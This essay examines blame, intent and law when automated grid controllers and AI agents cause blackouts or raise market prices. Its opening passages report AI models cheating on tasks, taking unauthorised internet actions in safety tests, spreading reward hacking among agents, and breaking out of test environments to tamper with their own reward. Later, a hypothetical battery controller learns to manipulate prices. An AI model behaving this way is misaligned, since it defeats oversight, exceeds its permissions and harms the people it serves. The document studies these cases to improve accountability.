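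A high rate of cheating also doesn't show that a model knows it is doing wrong. When the institute (UK AISI) asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and the institute acknowledges that some may have misunderstood the rules. A model that misunderstood the rules needs clearer ones, while one that knowingly broke them needs different training or a limit it can't override. But some models may also be more prone than others to misunderstand rules in their own favour. The Decoder quotes the institute's view that the specifics of training, "and not just raw capability", substantially shape how much a model cheats.

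### Whether to call the controller misconfigured

The best reason to use the word "misconfigured" is that it directs engineers to something they can fix. They can correct a penalty in minutes and check the result the same day, without first settling whether the controller had a goal. The word also discourages them from treating an ordinary mistake as a mystery about machine minds. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028, and one of its analysts suggests that the cause could be "a misplaced decimal". The worked case shows how small an error could be enough. For the optimiser, the word covers everything that went wrong, though it doesn't settle who should answer for the wrong figure.

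An investigator who finds a wrong setting may stop looking. But some controllers have a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way when given the opportunity, and correcting one setting removes only one opportunity. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is the clearest example. On 4 August 2026 the UK institute reported that it had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so the actions can't be blamed on a connection left open by mistake. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reported unauthorised actions by OpenAI's agents as well.

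Controlled experiments also show cheating carrying over from one task to another. In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, agents worked in teams that shared a record of their submissions. When agents that had seen a teammate cheat successfully were given a new problem and an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheating. If agents on a grid shared notes, operators might correct the setting one agent had exploited too late to stop the others from trying something similar.

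People can configure training badly too. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have done so. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It had not behaved as badly before this training. When Anthropic reviewed the environments it was actually using, it flagged more than 10% of them for faults that included misconfiguration. A model's disposition can therefore come from a wrong setting, and correcting the setting afterwards doesn't undo what the model has learned.

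The worked case could combine several of these problems. Suppose investigators find that engineers trained a switching policy with the penalty at 150, in a simulator where the district always had its second supply. They correct the penalty and retrain the policy, and it passes every test in that simulator. It will still cut off the district the first time the second supply is out. Before closing the case, the investigators should rerun the corrected controller with faults unrelated to the penalty, such as a missing supply line, an outdated line limit or a dead meter.

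## Who is responsible when nobody intended the outcome

Nobody at the grid company in the worked case wanted the district to lose power, and the optimiser that selected the outage cannot be held accountable for it. Residents may still feel that somebody is to blame. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where blame seems due but no person meets the conditions for it. The worked case is probably not one, because somebody entered 150 instead of 15,000 and somebody could have checked the figure. A responsibility gap is more likely with controllers that learn.

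### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias, of the University of Kassel in Germany, named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the particular facts surrounding her action and could freely choose among suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user, because it specifies what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
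3. A machine that keeps learning after delivery will do things that no manual specifies, so neither its maker nor its user can predict or control them.
4. Nobody is therefore responsible for what such a machine does, and it would be unjust to blame a person for it.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, in which Matthias describes a gradual loss of control as programming methods change. A programmer who writes every line can find and fix every error, but the designer of a neural network cannot read what it has learned and can only test it. A reinforcement learner that trains while in use has to try actions to find out how good they are, so mistakes are part of how it works, not a flaw in the product.

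Matthias's closest example to a power grid is an elevator system that learns the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the program has changed its own parameters since installation, while the building's owner did nothing except switch it on. Matthias argues that a person could not have supervised the system either, since nobody can follow 16 elevators in a 90-floor building in real time. He thought that society would not give up such machines and would have to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

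The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He thought nobody could fairly be blamed if such a weapon committed a war crime. The programmer may have warned the army of the risk, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less its choices are the programmer's. The commander did not choose the target. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow held that a war is just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use these weapons, whereas Matthias treated the gap as a problem to manage after deployment.

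Matthias's argument covers fewer grid controllers than it might seem to. Relays and optimisers do not learn, and anyone with access can read their settings. A trained switching policy usually stops learning before it is installed, so engineers can test the exact policy they will use. A language-model agent is more like Matthias's elevators if it rewrites its own notes and its supplier updates the model. Speed alone doesn't create a responsibility gap. An under-frequency relay acts faster than anyone could supervise, but its engineers can say in advance what it will do, so it is clear who is responsible for its threshold.

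### Blame for taking the risk

Matthias concedes in a note that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a system without proper warnings. But he calls this a different point, and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell.

According to *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argues that the user of an AI system is responsible for what it causes insofar as the user knowingly took a risk. On this view, a grid company that connects an unpredictable controller to a district's breaker can be negligent even if it could not have predicted the controller's particular command.

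The two sides disagree about how much a person has to know to be responsible. Matthias requires knowledge of the specific behaviour and does not accept statistics as a substitute. Even if 97% of elevators run close to their best performance, he writes, that does not rule out errors, so it does not help settle who is responsible. In everyday life, we blame people who knew less than that. A drunk driver does not know which pedestrian he will hit, or whether he will hit one, and we blame him because he should have known that the risk was high. So the first step of the argument requires too much knowledge, at least if it is meant to cover all blame.

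The claim about control is also weaker for a grid company than for Matthias's manufacturer, because the company sets the controller's permissions even though it may be unable to control each command. A company's claim that it had no alternative is also hard to believe when the older method is still in use nearby.

These replies do not cover every case. A company might test a learned controller thoroughly, tell its regulator about the remaining risk, and show that the controller causes fewer outages than the staff it replaced. If the controller then blacks out a district in a way that no test had suggested, it is hard to find negligence. But Matthias himself describes a technician who loses a remotely driven Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and says that in such accidents society blames nobody and shares the cost. The controller's rare errors could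 perhaps be treated the same way. A defender of the responsibility gap could answer that the Mars vehicle merely fell into a hole, whereas the controller selected the outage. That difference explains why residents would want to blame someone, but it does not show that anyone deserves blame.

### Several gaps, or none

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that there are four kinds of responsibility, each with its own gap. Matthias wrote about culpability, or whether anyone is rightly to blame. A gap in moral accountability arises when the people involved cannot explain what happened, and why, to those affected or to themselves. A gap in public accountability arises when an organisation cannot explain this to the public bodies that oversee it. A gap in active responsibility arises when people do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or cannot carry it out.

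It helps to treat these gaps separately because a company can close one without closing the others. After the freak outage just described, a company might have nobody to blame but still give the regulator a full account of what the controller did. Another might dismiss the engineer who last changed the settings and still be unable to tell residents why their district lost power.

Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a new responsibility gap. He argues that we hold people responsible in several ways, such as judging what their actions reveal about them, asking for their reasons and demanding that they put things right. He thinks these practices are flexible enough to cope with AI, and that some can even apply to the machine. A grid company can restrict or retrain a controller after an outage, which does part of what punishment does for people. Matthias could fairly reply that retraining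 a controller is not blaming it. They may disagree partly about how much the word "responsibility" should cover.

Peter Königs asks why a responsibility gap would matter if there were one. He is not convinced that such gaps would have bad consequences or make wars unjust. Sparrow's worry about just war has no clear counterpart on a grid, where the company is not trying to harm anyone. The worry about consequences is more serious, since people who expect no blame may take less care. But inspections can also make people careful, as can requiring the company to pay for outages whoever caused them. Residents would still want somebody blamed, and that can do harm if they blame the wrong person.

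### Measuring blameworthiness

The reply about risk becomes more precise with a definition that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give alongside their account of intention. It compares the action someone took, $a$, with each alternative, $a'$. For a bad outcome $\varphi$, let

$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi}=\max\big(0,\;P(\varphi\mid a)-P(\varphi\mid a')\big),$$

which is how much more likely the outcome was with $a$ than with $a'$. The degree of blameworthiness is

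$$db_N(a,\varphi)=\max_{a'}\;\delta_{a,a',\varphi}\cdot\frac{N-\max\big(c(a')-c(a),\,0\big)}{N}.$$

Here $c$ is the expected burden of an action on the person, such as time, effort or danger, and $N$ is a number larger than any of these burdens. The fraction reduces the blame when the better action would have been a greater burden. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying, we don't blame Bob much for Tom's death. Such excuses count for little when $N$ is large, and whoever applies the measure has to choose $N$.

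Suppose an engineer can either review the penalty setting before it takes effect or skip the review. The numbers here are invented. One setting in twenty contains a serious error, and a review finds nine in ten of these errors. If an error stays in, there is an 80% chance that the controller will needlessly black out a district within a year.

- If she skips the review, the chance of a needless blackout is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04.
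- If she does the review, it is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.004.

The difference is 0.036. The review takes two hours, and the company sets $N$ at 40 hours, so the fraction is 38/40 and her blameworthiness is 0.036 × 38/40, or about 0.034. If the review took 30 hours, the fraction would fall to 10/40 and her blameworthiness to 0.009.

The engineer might protest that she sincerely believed the chance of an error was one in a thousand, which would make the difference only 0.00072. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a doctor who sincerely believes that a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings. They hold that we should use the probability he would have assigned if he had read them. By that standard, if the company's records show one error in twenty settings and the engineer never looked, the difference is 0.036, fifty times the figure based on her own belief. The critics' reply to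 Matthias no longer works when nobody could have obtained a better estimate, because everyone's score then stays low.

The score of 0.034 is small, even though the omission left thousands of people without power, because most skipped reviews do no harm and the measure uses only the probabilities from before the action. Two engineers who skip the same review get the same score, even if only one of their districts loses power. That seems a fair way to judge the engineers, though residents would probably disagree. The formula also does not include the severity of the outcome, so a company would have to weigh that separately.

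The measure gives an odd result when people share a task. Suppose two engineers are responsible for the setting, each can reasonably expect the other to catch nine errors in ten, and costs are ignored. If the first engineer skips her review, she should put the chance of a blackout at 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.004. If she does it, the chance is 0.0004. Each engineer's score for skipping is therefore 0.0036. But both skip their reviews, so together they raise the chance from 0.0004 to 0.04. Their score as a pair is 0.0396, more than five times the sum of their individual scores.

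So most of the blame can go unassigned even when no AI is involved. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same problem among fishermen who each expect the others to overfish, and suggest also judging the group as if it were one agent. They leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members. This gives some support for treating a grid company itself as answerable, as List does, and for assigning each check to a named person who can't assume that somebody else will do it.

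### The person nearest the machine

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the reverse, in which a person absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. That person is usually the operator nearest to the machine, who may have had very little control over it.

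One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when a relief valve received the command to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators believed it had closed because the light was out, and they made the accident worse. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes more than the design of the light.

Grid companies could easily create the same arrangement with good intentions. In its 2024 white paper on AI in control rooms, NERC advises that the system operator should have the final input. This is sensible because an operator may have information that the software lacks. But NERC also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, and about operators who come to approve proposals out of habit. It also acknowledges that the allocation of risk is unsettled, which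 makes the person whose name is on the approval the easiest one to blame.

The measure of blameworthiness can show how much of that blame is fair. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent proposes disconnections and one in a hundred is needless. If the system operator approves everything on sight, each approval has a 1% chance of causing a needless outage. Her screen shows only total costs and she has thirty seconds, so even a careful check would catch only one bad proposal in ten. Checking would lower the chance to 0.9%, a difference of 0.1 percentage points. If the company gave her five minutes and showed her the idle reserve generator, she could catch eight in ten. Checking would then lower the chance to 0.2%, a difference of 0.8 percentage points.

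Her failure to check is eight times as blameworthy in the second control room, although she behaves identically in both. She could also avoid every needless outage by rejecting every proposal, but real overloads would then go unrelieved, so the formula gives that alternative little weight. The company decides what the screen shows and how long she has, so it also decides whether she can check a proposal or only sign off on it.

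### Whom people blame

Ordinary people seem less troubled by blaming a machine than philosophers such as Sparrow, who thought it absurd. Stuart and Kneer gave 513 participants a short story about an agent called Jarvis, who manages potato fields and knowingly risks polluting the groundwater with a new fertiliser. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot. Participants judged the three about equally wrong and about equally blameworthy, and attributed similar mental states to them. When offered the option to say that the robot only "knew" about the risk, in quotation marks, they mostly declined.

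In an earlier version of the paper, Stuart and Kneer also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. Knowledge had by far the largest effect on how wrong participants thought the action was, while whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot made no detectable difference overall. In the published paper, participants surprisingly blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people sense the danger of letting the responsible humans off when real harm has occurred. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly.

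People may judge a company less harshly for using a machine when they see the machine itself as more blameworthy. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart asked 347 participants to judge a farming company and the robot it used. Every version of the robot knew there was a 20% chance of pollution. The simplest version had no concept of pollution or human health. A more advanced version had both concepts and could reason about what people think and feel, and the most advanced also had something like emotions. Participants judged the two advanced robots much more reckless and blameworthy than the simple one, and emotions made no further difference. They also judged the company less reckless, and its decision to use the robot less wrong, when the robot was advanced.

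Kneer and Stuart conclude that blame moves from the owner to the machine. The result for blame itself just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), so the evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it first appears. Participants may instead have been judging the company's decision correctly, because putting its fields in the care of a robot with no concept of human health really is a worse decision.

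Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments in which British and American participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. The AI received an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user received 87 and the AI 47. In another version, the AI asks for money and a person chooses to hack the banks. That person scored above 90 and the AI below 30, so participants judged a human who chose the harmful means more harshly than an AI that did the same.

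Two changes to the story affected the user's ratings more than the AI's. Adding a developer who had skipped the safety tests lowered the user's ratings but barely affected the AI's. Describing the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, cut the user's blame from about 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. Engineers would normally describe such an agent this way, so a report on an outage involving controller 4 could have the same effect.

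These findings seem to conflict with the idea of a moral crumple zone, because the nearest person received little blame. But the user in the basic story had only made an innocent request, whereas a system operator with the final say has a duty to catch mistakes. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on cars shared by a human and an automated driver, in which people blamed the automated driver less when both had made an error. An operator who approves a bad proposal is in much the same position as that human driver.

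Nguyen and colleagues also tested how people reassign an AI's share of the blame when they can't assign it to the AI. They had 199 Americans act as jurors in stories about harm from AI, including one about an AI system deleting a business's data. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the checks, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

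Three jurors who had started with identical figures show the range of responses.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, after the change | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Second juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

The first juror moved all of the AI's share to the company. The second spread it in proportion to the existing shares. The third moved it to the victim and the user, and also reduced the company's share. Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 73% shifted some fault to the victim or the user, and 27% still did so after allowing for proportional spreading. In a grid case, the company would be the deployer and the user might be the system operator. Blame first assigned to the controller could therefore shift to the operator, or even to the residents.

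All these participants read brief stories in which the facts were certain, whereas an investigator has to discover them. Investigators' professional training may also weaken some of these tendencies. Still, the experiments suggest that how a company describes its controller can influence whom the public blames, so a company should be wary of announcing that "the AI decided".

### How the Iberian inquiry assigned causes

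The official investigation of the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal did not rely on any theory of machine intent, although automatic devices disconnected power plants and customers throughout the collapse. The causes that ENTSO-E (2026) lists from its panel's findings include oscillations, gaps in voltage control, differing practices for regulating voltage, rapid cuts in output, generators that disconnected, and uneven capacity to stabilise the grid.

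The expert panel on the blackout in Spain and Portugal had 49 members from grid companies, regional coordination centres and regulators, and its chairs came from two grid companies that the blackout had not affected. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), its purpose was to identify root causes and recommend improvements. An earlier factual report, quoted in WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E ‘Factual Report’ on ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’*, carried a warning that it was "not intended to allocate liability or responsibility to any party". It left enforcement to the competent authorities.

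The panel still made recommendations, 21 by Digital Substation's count. One is to test whether plants can restart a dead grid, both every three years and after any significant change to voltage regulators or protection systems. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, the inquiry served public accountability and active responsibility, and left others to decide culpability. Keeping culpability separate is useful in practice because people speak more freely to investigators who are not looking for someone to punish.

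The same method would need an extra step for controllers 3 and 4. The investigators could treat a relay as a fixed link in the chain of events because they knew its rule. If a language-model agent had opened the breakers, they would have needed to find out whether it had misread the voltage, followed a bad instruction or disregarded a limit. They would ask about its aims so that they could prevent the next blackout, which does not require blaming the agent.

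Missing data limited even this inquiry. Digital Substation reports that the panel could not fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before the collapse because there were too few phasor measurement units. These instruments record voltage and current many times a second with precise time stamps. The article also stresses that transmission and distribution network operators need standard ways to share data afterwards.

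### Records a grid company needs

When an automatic controller acts, no witness can fill such gaps from memory, so a company has to decide in advance which records to keep. In the worked case, it would need at least the following.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Every measurement and message the controller received, with times | What the controller had to go on |
| The exact software, model, instructions and settings in force | Whether a rerun gives the same command |
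| The intended value of each setting, and who entered and checked it | Whether 150 was a slip or a decision |
| The options the controller compared, with their costs | Why it preferred the outage to the generator |
| The controller's permissions, and who granted them | Who allowed it to disconnect a district |
| What the system operator saw, how long she had and what she did | Whether her approval was a real check |
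| Tests before deployment, and who accepted the remaining risk | Whether the company took reasonable care |
| Customers' meter readings | How much supply people really lost |

The third record is the easiest to overlook. Without it, the company could not prove the outage was a mistake, and residents might reasonably suspect that the company had valued their supply at 150 all along.

For a language-model agent, the company should keep the full text of the agent's instructions and notes, and a record of every call the agent made to other software. The company should also keep the agent's own explanations, but file them as output, not as evidence of causes. The agent should not have permission to edit any of these files.

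Approval records are useful only if they include ordinary days. A single approval is little evidence of whether the system operator was paying attention. If operators approved all of the last thousand proposals in the log, typically within four seconds, the company has evidence that they approve by habit and can act on it before an outage. It could also put a few deliberately bad proposals into a training simulator and count how many the operators reject.

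Some of this material may belong to a supplier. If the supplier replaces the model every few months and deletes the old version, nobody can rerun the controller that caused the outage. The company should therefore refuse to connect a controller to a breaker until the contract guarantees access to past versions.

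## Where the law asks about intent and where it does not

Most rules that apply to an ordinary blackout concern what happened and whether people took enough care. A grid company's legal position may therefore depend little on why a controller cut off a district, even if the company's records show exactly why. Intent matters mainly in serious crime and in rules against dishonesty, such as those for electricity markets.

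| Rule | Who answers | Does it require a guilty state of mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid reliability standards (US) | The registered company | No, but intent can raise the penalty |
| Negligence | Whoever failed to take reasonable care | No |
| Product liability (EU) | Mainly the manufacturer | No |
| AI Act duties (EU) | The system's provider and the company using it | No, but the provider's purpose helps decide whether they apply |
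| Ban on market manipulation (US) | Any person or company | Yes, at least recklessness |
| Ban on market manipulation (EU) | Any person or company | Generally not, except for attempts |
| Serious crimes | People and companies | Usually |

### Reliability standards

In the United States, NERC's reliability standards bind the companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid. One standard forbids a transmission company from exceeding certain critical limits for longer than a set time of at most 30 minutes. A company that does so breaks the standard whether a system operator missed an alarm, a relay failed or a language-model agent opened the wrong breaker. A controller cannot be the violator, because NERC registers companies, not devices.

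Intent matters when NERC and its regional bodies set the penalty. NERC's sanction guidelines treat intentional violations more severely and aim to stop companies from profiting when breaking a standard is an economic choice. Suppose an optimiser's settings put a price of 20,000 on exceeding a critical limit, and it exceeds the limit because every alternative costs more. If engineers chose that price knowing what could follow, the company made an economic choice in advance and the optimiser carried it out. If they meant to enter 2,000,000, the company made a mistake. Investigators would need to know what the engineers planned to tell the difference, but they could ignore the question of what the optimiser intended.

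The outage in the worked case might not violate any NERC standard, because these standards protect the wider grid rather than individual districts. Residents who wanted compensation would more likely sue for negligence.

### Negligence and defective products

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for it, under which someone is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden $B$ is less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

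$$B < P \times L,$$

where $P$ is the probability of the harm and $L$ its size. The earlier example of an engineer who skips a two-hour review fits this formula if $P$ is the amount by which the review lowers the chance of a needless blackout, which was 0.036. At the penalty the engineers had meant to enter, an hour's blackout costs 450,000, so the review is worth 0.036 × 450,000 = 16,200, far more than two hours of an engineer's time. Skipping it would be negligent even though she wished nobody any harm.

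Residents could still lose for reasons unrelated to AI. Many American grid companies supply power on terms that exclude liability for ordinary negligence. In the New York blackout of 1977, the system operator did not disconnect enough customers in time to save the rest of the network, and the state's highest court later upheld a finding of gross negligence against Consolidated Edison. But in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), the same court rejected a claim by a tenant who had fallen on unlit stairs in his building during the blackout. It held that the company owed him no duty because the landlord was its customer for the lighting there.

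Under European law, people injured by a defective product do not have to prove carelessness. A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, extends this rule to software, including AI systems. It covers products that reach the market after that date. Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

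The directive also partly answers Matthias's argument that nobody is responsible for what a machine learns after delivery. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge its safety, and the directive's preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A grid company could become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified a supplier's controller without the supplier's involvement, and some kinds of retraining might count as substantial modification.

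This helps less with blackouts than with other accidents. The directive compensates individuals for injury, damage to private property and lost personal data, but not for lost business. Electricity is also a product under these rules, so a controller that let the voltage rise too high could cost its owner more than one that cut off the supply. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a grid company liable as the producer of defective electricity after excess voltage damaged a customer's appliances.

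### The AI Act and the provider's purpose

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anything has gone wrong. Its "high-risk" category includes AI systems used as safety components in the supply of electricity. Providers of these systems must manage risks, document the design, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. The companies that use them must keep the logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the systems.

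These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for this group of systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2030. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones afterwards. A grid company could therefore install an exempt controller in 2028. It is less clear whether retraining the controller's switching policy every month counts as changing its design.

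The regulation also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The provider determines that purpose, so the purpose that matters under the Act is that of the people who supply the controller. The preamble excludes systems meant only for functions such as optimising performance or automating work.

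On this basis the optimiser in the worked case would probably fall outside the high-risk category, although it left a district without power. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) likewise exclude tools that only improve efficiency or cost. But the amended definition has a second branch, which covers any component whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The draft, published in May before the amendment became law in July, gives this branch little weight. Even under this branch, a lawyer could argue that the optimiser did not malfunction, since it calculated correctly from the number it had.

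An under-frequency relay protects the grid more directly than any of the other controllers, but it is almost certainly exempt because the Act does not count a device as AI if it only follows rules written by people. A learned switching policy that protects overloaded lines from damage is a much better candidate, though it would also have to be for use by a company that a member state has officially identified as critical.

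The draft is least helpful on advisory systems such as language-model agents. It classifies a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns as high-risk. It excludes one that warns the control room of an expected outage so that a system operator can switch loads. In both examples software detects a problem and a person decides what to do, so a provider could struggle to tell which one describes its product. The Commission justifies the exclusion by saying that the warning system is only one safeguard among several. That may be true of the system's design, but it is less true in a control room where operators have come to rely on the warnings.

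### A battery that learns to raise prices

Intent becomes much more important when a controller trades. Suppose a company owns a grid battery that can deliver 100 megawatts for an hour, and a reinforcement learner rewarded for revenue decides how much to offer. Every seller receives the price of the most expensive supply needed to meet demand. If the battery offers everything, the price is 50 per megawatt-hour. If it holds back 40 megawatts, a more expensive gas plant has to run, and the price rises to 120.

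| Power offered | Market price | Battery's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 50 | 5,000 |
| 60 megawatts | 120 | 7,200 |

The controller learns to offer 60 megawatt-hours. It earns an extra 2,200 and keeps 40 to sell later. If customers buy 1,000 megawatt-hours in that hour, they pay 70,000 more in total. Nobody told the controller to raise prices, and nobody at the company has noticed this.

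In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) polices this market. The rule in FERC's *Prohibition of Energy Market Manipulation* forbids schemes to defraud, false or misleading statements about material facts, and practices that operate as a fraud. It also requires scienter, a guilty state of mind. *Intent to Manipulate Energy Markets* (2023), an article in the *Energy Law Journal*, explains that this requirement works as it does in cases about fraud in financial markets. When FERC (2006) adopted the rule, it accepted recklessness, but not negligence, as sufficient.

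On the first day, then, the company has probably not manipulated the market, because none of its people knew or ignored an obvious risk. Suppose an analyst reports a month later that prices jump whenever the battery holds back power, and her manager leaves the controller running. The controller still makes the same offers, but now somebody has the required state of mind. Investigators would also have less evidence than usual, because a reinforcement learner sends no messages. FERC relied heavily on traders' messages about moving prices in its 2013 case against the bank Barclays.

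FERC would also have to show fraud, and a seller who offers less power has not necessarily lied. FERC's definition of fraud includes actions taken to obstruct a well-functioning market, but that also requires intent. The company could be held liable more easily if the controller wrongly reports to the market operator that only 60 megawatts are available. A separate FERC rule requires sellers to give accurate information, and a company that breaks it has to show that it took due care, even if it meant no harm.

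Batteries often have a good reason to hold back power, since energy sold at noon is not available in the evening. The behavioural test of intent can help to distinguish this from holding back power to raise the price. Engineers retrain the controller in a simulated market where the price is 120 whatever the battery offers. If the original controller held back power to raise the price, the retrained one has no reason to, because selling all 100 megawatts would earn 12,000. If the original was saving energy for an evening price of 150, the retrained one will still save it. In the first case, the higher price was a means to more revenue, so the original controller directly intended it, at least if we count the controller and its training together.

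### The European rule on manipulation

The EU's energy market regulation, known as REMIT, depends less on intent. It prohibits trading behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also prohibits behaviour that secures a price at an artificial level, unless the trader can show that its reasons were legitimate and that it followed accepted market practice. A regulator could therefore pursue the battery's owner from the first day. The company would have to explain why it held the power back, and pointing to the controller's profit calculation would be a weak explanation.

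Intent does matter for attempts, because under REMIT someone attempts to manipulate the market only if they intend to produce a false signal or an artificial price. If a spare hydro plant had unexpectedly kept the price at 50, the company could have argued that nobody intended anything and that its controller had merely sold less power than it could have.

Since 2024, REMIT has also required companies that trade by algorithm to keep effective controls over their systems and to notify regulators that they trade this way. A company that never checked how its battery affected prices could break this rule even if the price was not artificial. This makes ignorance a weaker excuse in Europe than in the United States. The disadvantage is that honest sellers may have to justify an unusual offer long after they made it. "Artificial" is also hard to define when a battery's true cost depends on a forecast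 of tomorrow's price.

### Serious crimes

Most serious crimes require intention, knowledge or something close to them. American federal law punishes anyone who "knowingly and willfully" damages an energy facility, and nobody in the worked case did that. If a resident who depended on a ventilator had died during the outage, a murder conviction under English law would require an intention to kill or cause serious injury. A jury may infer this intention if the defendant knew that such harm was virtually certain, which corresponds to oblique intent. The engineer who entered 150 neither intended such harm nor knew it was virtually certain.

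But a company can commit a serious crime through carelessness alone. In 2020, Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian grid company, pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its worn equipment started a wildfire. The charge did not require proof that the company wanted the fire or knew it would happen. A company that left a dangerous controller connected for years despite warnings might face a similar charge.

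### Filling in the missing state of mind

Rules that require a guilty mind work poorly in the battery case, because the conduct is harmful and looks purposeful but no one at the company had that purpose. Lawyers have proposed several ways to deal with this.

One approach is to attribute to the company whatever its people knew, even if no individual knew all of it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to treat a bank's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge. Suppose one analyst knows that the battery holds back power on tight days, and another knows that prices jump on those days, but they never speak. Under this approach, the company would be treated as knowing both facts, and together they would show that its battery raises prices.

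Combining knowledge in this way can produce a guilty mind that no individual had, much as the panel of engineers reached a decision that two of its three members opposed. Some American courts refuse to do this in securities fraud cases and look for at least one responsible official with a guilty state of mind. Their refusal matters here because *Intent to Manipulate Energy Markets* advises energy lawyers to use securities cases as a guide to scienter. Combining knowledge also fails if nobody knew any of the pieces, which gives companies a reason not to look for them. Liability for recklessness weakens that incentive but does not remove it, since a company can always argue that the risk was not obvious.

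Courts can also look at what the programmer knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether a trader who benefited from automated cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market price had known that the other side was mistaken. The majority looked at what the trader's programmer knew from when he wrote the program up to the time of the trades. This approach suits an optimiser, whose formula shows what its programmer was trying to achieve. It reveals much less about the battery, whose programmer may have known only that the reward was revenue.

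A second option is to treat the controller's behaviour as evidence of intent. Ashton's definitions of intent support this approach because he drew their conditions from criminal law. A court could accept the fixed-price experiment as evidence that the battery held back power to raise the price, and then attribute that aim to the company that deployed it. Gervais and Nay (2026) make a related proposal in *The Phantom Agent*. They cite experiments in which AI agents persist in goals and form new strategies, and suggest factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They keep this separate from whether the system is a legal person, so that attribution, in the law firm Jones Walker's summary, "can operate without status".

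The evidence might not be enough for a prosecutor, because it could establish direct intent to raise the price without establishing fraud. Every seller wants high prices, and the experiment does not show that the controller represented the market as something it could deceive. The two sides' experts could also get different answers by choosing different variables or alternatives. And a company that had tested its controller carefully might be labelled a manipulator because of an aim its tests had missed.

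Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, favour a third option. They hold that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do, and warn that law that depends on intention might "immunize the use of AI programs from liability". They propose objective standards, which courts already use in many areas. A court can presume that someone intended the foreseeable results of an action, or require reasonable care regardless of intent. Ayres and Balkin place responsibility on the people and companies that design and use the programs, not on the programs themselves, and argue that those people and companies should not owe less care because they have replaced an employee with software.

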